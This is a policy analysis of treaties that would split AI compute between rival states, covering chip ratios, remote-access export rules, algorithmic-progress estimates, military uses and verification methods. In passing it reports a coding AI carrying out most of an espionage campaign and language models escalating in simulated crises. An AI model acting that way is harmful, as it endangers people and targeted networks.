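One difficulty is that the owners may expect different things to happen. The paper shows that if they do, the best policy for both has to give more weight over time to the owner whose predictions turn out better, rather than keep their priorities at a fixed ratio. Suppose A's wishes start with a weight of 60 and B's with 40. A thinks a certain crisis has a 90 per cent chance of ending peacefully, and B thinks the chance is 30 per cent. To find the new weights, we multiply each owner's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened. If the crisis ends peacefully, that gives 0.6 ×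 0.9 = 0.54 for A and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for B, or 82:18. If it doesn't, the result is 0.06 for A and 0.28 for B, or 18:82.

Both states could willingly sign such an agreement, because each expects to be right. But after the crisis, one of them would have less than a fifth of the say over a powerful system, and so a strong reason to leave the agreement. A border that divides territory 60:40 stays where it is even if one side's forecast turns out to be wrong.

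### A ratio that needs constant supply

Borders also do not move just because economies grow, but the ratio between two sides' stocks of chips shifts whenever one side adds to its stock faster than the other. Both sides are adding chips quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects companies and governments to spend almost $1 trillion on data centres worldwide in 2026. The biggest American technology companies account for some $670 billion of that, about 2 per cent of US GDP.

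Suppose A has 6 million chips and B has 4 million, a 60:40 split. Over the next year, A's factories make another 6 million and B's make 1 million. If each side keeps what it makes, A will have 12 million and B will have 5 million, or about 71:29. To stay at 60:40, B would need 6.8 million of the 17 million, so A would have to supply it with 1.8 million chips that year, and more in later years if the gap in production continued. By Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output, the real production gap is wider.

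The agreement would therefore work more like a long-term supply contract than a border. A could undo it by stopping its shipments, without sending troops. Beijing may not want to depend on such a contract. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips it can buy with a licence, because it is trying to build its own chip industry. If that is its aim, Beijing would want its share to include factories as well as chips.

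### Renting compute abroad

An army or a farmer has to be on a piece of land to use it, but a company in Shanghai can use chips in Malaysia remotely. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

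On the rounded figures used earlier, the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, a ratio of 88:12. If China also used compute from third countries, and this made up a quarter of its total, it would be using about 2.7 million and the ratio would be 84:16. If it made up a third, China would be using 3 million and the ratio would be 83:17.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), American officials used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. This changed on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on overseas data centres. The restrictions are meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues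 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). They took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 758 H100s) to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when the customer who signs the contract is a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company, or a firm outside China that trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre won't tell its supplier enough about its customers, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use.

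The rule also applies to chips already in place. A data centre that begins renting to a Chinese company on this scale may need permission for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies also need licences to ship the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American.

In effect, the United States now assigns rented compute to the country where the user's parent company has its headquarters. A treaty could do the same and count rented chips towards that country's share. The treaty's rule would have to apply to both sides, whereas the American rule limits only the countries on a US list.

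The threshold would need more work because it applies only to a single site or a group of linked sites. A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected data centres. It couldn't easily combine them for one training run, but it could run trained models on all 7,000. A single site just below the threshold could also complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft would ban training, in about a month at half its peak speed.

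Bessent said on 20 November that remote access "has been curtailed", but the rule had taken effect only the day before, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to act alone.

### Military work in civilian data centres

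A border divides land and also helps keep two armies apart, but nothing comparable separates civilian from military work inside a data centre. The Pentagon buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which together with Meta own most of the world's AI compute. A government that wanted more military compute in a crisis could ask its suppliers to move other customers' work off their machines.

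Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the clusters that train superintelligence away from the chips that armed forces use for inference, so that inspectors could visit the training clusters without seeing military systems. This would create something like a border between two buildings, but a government could cross it by sending military work to the training clusters over a network.

The November rule makes a similar distinction between types of software. It exempts compute that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, as long as the supplier reports the customer and the amount of compute. Systems that generate text or images don't qualify. A treaty could define military or civilian use as precisely, but an operator could still load different software the day after filing its report.

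Documented cases of a state secretly switching a civilian cluster to military work are hard to find. No treaty forbids such a switch today and governments have no need to hide one, so the shortage of cases is weak evidence of what states would do under a treaty.

### Three events under a 60:40 agreement

Suppose states A and B sign a treaty allowing A to own 6 million chips and B 4 million. Only A has the best model. Each state's armed forces use 5 per cent of its chips, which is 300,000 for A and 200,000 for B. A third country that hasn't signed the treaty has 2 million chips.

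B's spies then copy A's best model. The third country rents all its chips to companies in B, and B's government later switches a million civilian chips to military work.

| | Chips owned (A : B) | Chips in use (A : B) | Best model | Chips in military use (A : B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 60 : 40 | 60 : 40 | A only | 60 : 40 |
| After the copying | 60 : 40 | 60 : 40 | Both | 60 : 40 |
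| After the rental | 60 : 40 | 50 : 50 | Both | 60 : 40 |
| After the military conversion | 60 : 40 | 50 : 50 | Both | 20 : 80 |

The split in chip ownership never changes, so if the treaty counts only ownership, B has complied throughout. But A has lost its lead in models and usable compute, and B's armed forces now have four times as many chips as A's.

The copying is the hardest of these to reverse. A can improve its security and train a better model, but it can't take back the copied one, whereas a government that lost a province in 1940 could hope to recover it.

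The rental is easier to deal with. The treaty could count rented chips towards B's 4 million, so B would have to switch off 2 million of its own to use the third country's. Without such a clause, A could rent chips too, but it would need 3 million to restore the 60:40 split. How much A loses in the meantime depends on how steep the contest is.

A can respond to B's conversion by moving 900,000 of its own civilian chips to military work. B can then move more, and so can A, until every chip serves the armed forces. The military split would then be 60:40 again if the third country had cut B off, and 50:50 if it hadn't. So the treaty would mainly set the balance at full mobilisation. That balance would matter a great deal in a long war, but a short war might end before A had finished moving its civilian customers off the chips.

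### Where the comparison still holds

The standard example leaves out land that one country owns and another uses. Britain leased most of Hong Kong's land from China for 99 years, starting in 1898, and many countries let foreign armies use bases on their soil. Governments specified in writing who could use the land, for what and until when. A compute treaty could include the same kind of terms for rented chips.

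Chips are also easier to divide than much of the land people fight over, because people have no ancestral ties to data centres. But most of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which Goddard includes among the territories that appear indivisible. Two governments could agree on how to share the chips and still refuse any compromise over the island.

The comparison with territory works best for military tasks that need huge numbers of chips for long periods, such as training the largest models or running hundreds of thousands of copies at once. If a 60:40 ratio also covered rented chips, a state with the smaller share that stole its rival's best model would still have only two thirds as many chips as its rival to run it on.

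## How closely military capability follows compute

A 60:40 split of chips is worth negotiating over only if chips give a state the military power its rival fears. That requires more compute to make AI more capable, and more capable AI to make armed forces more effective. Researchers have measured the first link much more than the second, though their results differ widely.

### How quickly a ceiling loosens

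Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same level of capability. If the compute required falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. In two years, a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run would therefore allow models that take nine times as much compute to train today.

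The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval is a halving every 5 to 14 months, which gives a yearly reduction of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The later stages have since become more important.

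A more recent estimate is about six times a year. Tests of AI models soon become too easy to tell new models apart, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single scale covering 179 models. They then related capability to training compute with the equation

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is the FLOP used to train it. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k at 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, then, the same capability needed less compute by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

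This figure is very uncertain because the estimate of k depends on only twelve models, four from each of three generations of Meta's Llama. The second generation implies a gain of a factor of 4 a year, and the third a factor of 20. With statistical error included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives higher figures because it measures how quickly latecomers catch up. For each level of capability, the author started with the first model to reach it and tracked the decline in the least compute any later model used to match it. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgment was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold decline the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

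The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives results for individual levels of capability that range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. One critic suspected that two unusually wasteful models accounted for the result. When the author removed them, the average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, but the median stayed at 16. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also fit the faster trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B was released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the compute.

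Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What a cap of 10^25 FLOP allows after two years, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 9 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 10^27 |
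| MIRI, catch-up, median | 16 times | 2.6 × 10^27 |
| MIRI, catch-up, weighted average | 60 times | 3.6 × 10^28 |

If methods improved sixfold each year, a cap of 10^25 would, in a little over two and a half years, allow as much capability as a cap of 10^27, the highest of the proposed ceilings, allows now. To hold capability steady, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. After two years, it would need to be about 1.1 × 10^24 if methods improved threefold each year, or 2.8 × 10^23 if they improved sixfold. If governments planned for the slower rate and the true rate was sixfold, their cap would by then be four times too high.

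A fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP on training compute would have banned GPT-4 but allowed DeepSeek-V3.2, a stronger model. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the combined scale. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 146, according to Epoch AI.

Compute is an imperfect guide to capability even among models of the same age. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, although Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-5 used only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26.

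### Why a cap might decay more slowly

The catch-up rates probably overstate how fast a worldwide cap would loosen, because latecomers can learn from developers ahead of them. If a treaty stopped everyone at 10^25 FLOP, nobody would be building larger models to imitate, though developers could keep learning for some time from the larger models already in use.

Some improvements in method also depend on growing compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from modern language models one at a time. Most of the innovations less than doubled efficiency. Together, those they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, far short of the 22,000-fold gain Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

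Much of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grows with compute. In one comparison from the same experiments, described by Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Some of the progress that appeared to come from inventing better methods therefore came from developers using more compute with the Transformer.

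A run cap would stop this kind of gain. Epoch AI calculates from these results that efficiency at about 10^23 FLOP improved by only 2.2 times a year. At that rate, two years after a cap of 10^25 FLOP was set, a run at the cap could achieve what would have taken about 5 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at no more than about 10^18 FLOP, extrapolated the rest, and left out most gains from better data. Epoch AI notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

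Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed ceiling obsolete within a few years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a panel that would revise the ceiling regularly, but the panel would need to notice when progress sped up. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their combined scale detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised false alarms 38 per cent of the time when nothing had changed.

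### Why a ratio lasts longer

Better methods do less damage to a ratio. By the equation above, the gap in capability between two states, A and B, is

k ln(F_A / F_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If A and B have equally good methods and data, the second term is zero and the gap depends only on the ratio of their training compute. If that ratio stays fixed and their methods improve at the same rate, both states' models get better every year but neither state gains on the other. Fixing the ratio can therefore preserve a balance between them, but it doesn't limit how dangerous their AI becomes.

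The equation also gives a rough estimate of the lead that a given chip ratio produces. Suppose each state puts the same fraction of its chips into its largest training run. With k at 0.168, a 60:40 split puts A ahead by 0.168 × ln 1.5, or about 0.07 units. The leading models have gained about 0.55 units a year, so this lead is about six weeks of progress. At 88:12, today's rough ratio of American to Chinese chips, the gap is about 0.33 units, or seven months.

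| Split of training compute | A's lead at the recent pace of progress | A's lead if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | none | none |
| 60:40 | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| 88:12 | 7 months | 13 months |

The last column uses the slower pace of about 0.3 units a year that better methods alone would bring, so the same gap in capability takes longer to cross. These leads depend on k, which is uncertain. Across the three generations of Llama, k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20, so a 60:40 split gives a lead of about five to eight weeks at the recent pace.

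Whether six weeks matters depends on how steep the contest is, as measured by the exponent m discussed earlier. The figure at least helps explain why Washington and Beijing could see the same treaty differently. If the split moved from 88:12 to 60:40, the United States would lose most of its lead in time, even though it would still have 50% more chips than China.

All this assumes that both sides' methods improve equally fast. Suppose A's methods become three times as efficient each year and B's six times. After two years, A's 60 chips do the work of 540 of today's chips, and B's 40 do the work of 1,440. The treaty still gives A a 60:40 advantage in chips, but the ratio of effective compute is 27:73.

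Publication, theft and the movement of researchers between companies tend to keep rival countries' AI methods similar. If one government classified its best research, their methods could diverge, and its rival might learn of a breakthrough only when new models appeared. A negotiator for the weaker side might therefore care as much about access to published research as about raising its share of the chips by a few percentage points.

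Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that even when both sides use the same methods, the side with more compute may benefit more from them. When they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the gain from using Transformers was four times as large with about thirty times as much compute. If another innovation followed that pattern, a 60:40 split in compute would have the same effect as a 64:36 split under the older methods, and 88:12 the same effect as 94:6. This would probably not happen often, because most of the innovations they tested helped equally at every size, but one more innovation on the scale of the Transformer could increase the advantage of the side that already had more compute.

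### Learning from a rival's model

A state with fewer chips can also catch up by training its model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. The state only needs to put questions to the better model and record the answers, whereas theft requires access to the model's file.

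In the equation, distillation raises b without changing F, so an inspector who checked only training compute would see nothing unusual. A leader can make distillation harder by restricting who uses its models. Companies already do this to one another. MIRI's post cites a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's employees from its model Claude. A state that kept its best military models secret would deny followers the models' outputs altogether, but it would also give up the revenue from selling access.

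The best evidence on how far followers lag comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) reports a longer lag of six to seven months in cyber skills, where the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

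These estimates of the lag may be too short, because developers can tune their models to well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. On that basis, the general lag could be closer to eight months than four.

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the lag is also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States. The lag is close to the seven months that the equation gives for an 88:12 split, but this could easily be a coincidence. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows exactly how they divide their chips between training and other work, or how much they have learned from American models.

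For bargaining, a lag of four to eight months means that a smaller share of compute delays a state's access to a new capability but rarely denies it for good. The lag is close to the six months Gan assumed in modelling a pause. Such a delay matters little if the capability takes a year to turn into a working weapon, but it could matter a great deal if the capability is a way into an enemy's networks that can be used as soon as it is ready.

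### More compute for each answer

Developers can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question, which a run cap does not limit. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers. They also found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69.

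Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts give a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and 300 give a 95 per cent chance. This helps only when someone can recognise the right answer. That is easy when breaking into a computer, because the attack either works or fails. MIRI's post cites a study in which language models produced working attacks on software for about $24 each. Repetition is much less useful for judging whether an enemy is about to invade, because a general with 300 conflicting answers would not know which to believe.

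A stock cap does restrict this use of compute, but the restriction also loosens over time. According to another study by Gundlach and colleagues that MIRI's post cites, better methods have cut the cost of running a model of a given quality to about a third each year. Under the earlier 60:40 agreement, B had 4 million chips and could run 500,000 copies of a model at eight chips each. After two years at this rate, B could run 4.5 million copies of an equally good model on the same chips. A could run 6.75 million, so the ratio would still be 60:40.

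### From a capable model to an effective army

The political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that any such ratio carries over to the battlefield. He uses the term "input theory" for the view that data, computing power and algorithms are direct sources of military strength, and objects that "military power is not a simple production function" (Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*). The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still did not win decisively.

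His reasons are mostly economic. Lindsay's earlier *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) describes today's AI as cheap prediction, meaning that it uses available information to fill in what is missing. As prediction gets cheaper, good data and human judgment about what to do with the results become more valuable, because people use them alongside it. Companies can supply both because they work under stable rules and repeat the same transactions millions of times, whereas armies fight rarely and against opponents who try to deceive them.

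Suppose an army wants AI to find enemy vehicles in drone video, but has good pictures of only half the types the enemy uses. Doubling its chips would let it search more video for the types it can already recognise. It might learn more about the other types by capturing a vehicle. The enemy can change its camouflage, feed false data into the system or move the fighting to places where the army has never used it.

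Lindsay finds an early version of this argument in the dispute over SDI, the missile shield that divided Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on SDI's software because he thought nobody could make it reliable. Even with more computing power, the programmers would have had to guess what Soviet missiles and decoys looked like, and nobody could have tested the whole system before the war it was meant for.

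If Lindsay is right, a lead in chips produces a much smaller lead in military power, which makes the contest less steep and a 60:40 split easier to accept. He expects AI to be most useful for the military tasks that most resemble civilian work, such as supply, administration, medicine and intelligence analysis. Advantages in these tasks help an army over months and years but are unlikely to let it disarm an enemy overnight.

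Lindsay also points out that AI can change how much each side loses by fighting, as well as the odds of winning. In the running example, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and both would accept a deal that gives A any share from 0.5 to 0.7. If machines replaced enough soldiers to halve those losses, the range would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.65, even if the treaty kept the odds the same. He thinks AI could also increase the losses, as drones have done in Ukraine, where both sides use them to wear each other down. That would widen the range.

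Lindsay's argument has held up better for land warfare than for cyber operations. In 2023 he thought of AI as a tool that needed people to define each problem, and he called AI with broad human-like abilities science fiction. Two years later, Anthropic's coding tool carried out most of a Chinese espionage campaign by itself. Cyber operations also meet several of the conditions he lists as favourable to automation. The data are already digital, the goal is often clear, and an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt has worked. Land warfare meets few of these conditions, so compute probably matters most in cyber operations.

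### An untested hypothesis

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, suggest almost the opposite of Lindsay's view in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They hypothesise that compute tracks specific risks more closely in military AI than in AI generally. If so, governments could limit compute in military systems without restricting civilian developers.

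Fujimoto and Benz present no evidence that military capability follows compute, and they say that this needs testing. They propose studying how compute affects autonomous weapons, tactical decisions and strategic planning. Researchers could, for example, train models with increasing amounts of compute, give them the same simulated battle and see how quickly results improved as compute increased. If performance levelled off early, a compute limit would do little to restrain that kind of system.

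Some of the research that Fujimoto and Benz cite suggests that military capability does not follow compute closely. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, five language models played national leaders in simulated crises, and all of them tended to escalate. One was Llama 2, which was already far less capable than the best model available. A later study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger of escalation. A model that gives a president bad advice may therefore need no more compute than one that gives good advice.

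A limit on military compute alone would also require inspectors to tell military systems from civilian ones, the problem that puts AI in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone. The hypothesis could therefore be hard to use in a treaty even if it is correct.

### Thresholds and copies

Training compute and inference compute contribute to military power in different ways. Training can have a threshold effect, because some tasks are nearly impossible for a model until it is good enough and then quickly become routine. For example, if a cyberattack has 50 steps that must all work, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in about 60 per cent of attempts.

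A threshold of this kind is hard to share out, because when A's model crosses it and B's doesn't, A can do something B can't, however close their shares of compute. Under a 60:40 agreement, the equation suggests B would cross it about six weeks after A. A low run cap could keep both states below the threshold for a time, but both would eventually cross it as methods improved.

Inference compute divides more smoothly because it sets how many copies of a model a state can run. If A can search all of an enemy's software for flaws in 10 days, B, with two thirds as many chips, can search all of it in 15 days or two thirds of it in 10. A stock cap therefore gives negotiators something close to a divisible good, as long as both sides have similar models and the task is large enough to use all the copies.

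Many military tasks are much smaller than that. A drone has to carry its own processor to keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, and the processor has to be small and use little power. If a state built a million drones, each with a processor a hundredth as fast as an H100, together they would have the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a quarter of one per cent of B's 4 million chips. If the model that recognises targets took 10^21 FLOP to train, a tenth of the lowest monitoring threshold in the MIRI draft, a single H100 at full speed could train it in about 12 days.

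The amount of compute needed for intelligence analysis can vary widely. Language models break text into short pieces called tokens, and a model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Suppose an agency intercepts a billion messages a day, averaging 100 tokens each. If its chips run at a tenth of their top speed, it needs roughly 2,000 H100s for the model to read every message once. If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning about each message, the agency needs about 200,000 H100s, as many chips as B's entire armed forces used in the earlier example.

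### Where a compute limit would bind

A run cap matters for tasks that need a better model than anyone can train under the cap, and a stock cap matters for tasks that need a large part of a state's chips. The table's entries are inferences from the evidence above, and assume a run cap of 10^25 FLOP and a 40 per cent share of the chips.

| Military use | Effect of the run cap | Effect of the smaller share |
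|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone in flight | Almost none | Almost none |
| Managing supplies and repairs | Small | Small |
| Sorting intercepted messages | Small, since existing models can do much of it | Large only if models reason at length about each message |
| Finding a few flaws in an enemy's software | Large until methods improve | Small |
| Attacking thousands of networks at once | Large until methods improve | Large |
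| Research to build better AI | Large | Large |

Even the 200,000 chips for analysing messages are only 5 per cent of B's 4 million, so B could take them from civilian users. Its smaller share of compute would limit B when several demands of this size arose at once, most likely in a long war or during an attempt to automate AI research.

A compute agreement would therefore do very little to limit the weapons people usually associate with military AI. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips could still field large numbers of autonomous drones if it had the factories to build them, so governments worried mainly about drones would need to count the drones themselves. The agreement would have much more effect on very large cyber campaigns, intelligence work that relies on reasoning that uses a lot of compute, and the race to build more capable models.

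## Can compute limits be checked without giving away secrets?

To enforce a stock cap, each government has to know how many chips the other has, where they are and who holds them. A run cap also requires a record of what the chips did, because a state could use declared chips for a forbidden training run. Verification, by which one state gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, is therefore much more intrusive for data centres under a run cap.

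The extra information is also more sensitive. A list of data centres could help an enemy pick targets, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A full account of a training run covers the code, the data and the finished model, and a rival that obtained those could skip most of the work of producing them.

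Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper not yet formally peer-reviewed, break verification into four questions. Did the declared chips do the work the state says they did? Did that work follow the rules? Did the same chips do anything else? Does the state have chips it never declared? A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so if inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the scheme has about a 20 per cent chance of catching a careful cheat.

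One proposal combines six layers of checks: security features in chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. These checks cover only activity that uses thousands of chips for months.

### Counting and locating chips

Supply-chain records are the natural place to start checking compute limits, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up a registry of the chips' owners and locations in less than a year. A registry would reveal who has bought chips and how many. This information is commercially sensitive, but a rival couldn't learn anything from it about anyone's models.

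Existing records identify the owners of most frontier AI chips but the locations of few. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It has identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, although it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. Plan A expects to miss 1.5 per cent.

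A trusted server can also help to verify where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this check as non-invasive but novel, meaning that officials do not yet use it to enforce export controls. The check depends on a secret key inside each chip and fails if a government can extract the key. Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that a working system was two to four years away.

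Satellites can observe data centres without the host country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can reliably detect those drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building, while smaller sites use the same kind as hospitals and supermarkets. The evidence for this cut-off is thin, since it comes from one researcher's classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

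Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which draw a lot of power at a steady rate. But smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too, and foreign inspectors would need the local utility to hand over the records.

Inspections are the most dependable way to confirm a declared stock of chips, and inspectors don't have to count everything. Suppose a state declares 4 million chips but has secretly moved 1 per cent of them. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and jointly watched exits can then show whether chips leave between visits. Scher and Thiergart think most of this could be running within two years, and the START nuclear treaty is a precedent for it. It is harder to persuade a government to let foreign inspectors into the building, where they can see how the machines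 are laid out and connected.

### Checking what the chips did

A chip could keep a record of its computations and sign it with its secret key, so nobody could alter the record unnoticed. Baker and colleagues consider this the most informative method, because all the others infer a chip's activity from outside. Some chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which can let inspectors test a state's model without seeing it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic.

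Today's chips are probably not secure enough to rely on against a government. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own chip security features and those of its competitor AMD. A state may also distrust chips that its rival designed. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. In Baker and colleagues' illustration, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would cost $600 billion.

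It would be much cheaper to build better security into new chips and wait for them to supply most of the world's compute. If total compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, chips made from now on will supply 60 per cent of it after one year and 84 per cent after two. Inspectors would still have to watch the old chips in some other way.

Network taps copy a random sample of the data passing between machines so that inspectors can compare it with what the declared work should produce. Technicians can fit some kinds to existing data centres, but a tap that captured everything chips send each other would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. Each side would also worry that the other had hidden spying equipment in the taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that both sides could trust, but the design is only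 schematic so far and does not deal with undeclared chips.

Governments could also restrict the network instead of monitoring it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. Pods that train a model together have to exchange updates to its parameters repeatedly. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, which takes about 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second line. A written answer to a user takes only a few kilobytes, so pods could still run finished models. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code. The limits would hinder some legitimate work with images and video, and they could stop working if developers learned to train with much less communication.

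Another method is to repeat random pieces of a declared training run on other computers. If the results match, the state probably did the work it declared. But the state has to submit its code, data and intermediate versions of the model, which are its most sensitive material. Baker and colleagues would therefore use a "trusted cluster", a small data centre in which the inspectors supply and run the chips while the inspected state controls what leaves the building. The only output might be a pass or a fail. Governments would still have to build these clusters, and researchers don't yet have a complete way to recognise records forged to pass the test.

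Power meters reveal less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for the pattern of training in a data centre's electricity use, five minutes at a time, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Even the best-disguised training runs set it off several times as often. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a data centre that did no training would cause about three alarms a day. If disguised training set off the test in 4 per cent of windows, there would be about twelve. The difference becomes clearer with each day of monitoring. The disguises that work best also slow the training or make it less efficient. But detecting training doesn't show whether the run is within the cap.

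### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Anyone working on such a project could report a violation. A whistleblower programme needs no new technology, and it can protect secrets because staff only have to answer agreed questions about compliance. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise recommends protecting employees who attest to whether their employer's claims are true.

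Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each person has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent with 300 people and 14 per cent with 30. The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and the real one may be lower because a government would pick its staff for loyalty. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without the other state's consent, but they may be unwilling to show third countries how they got it.

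### How much could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a combination of methods would find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try to hide them, they would not rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to hide. The table shows their estimates and how long each site would take to reach three of the proposed run caps with its chips running at half their top speed.

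| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Chance of discovery | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Low | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Good, unless the state conceals it | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | High, but not certain if the state conceals it | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

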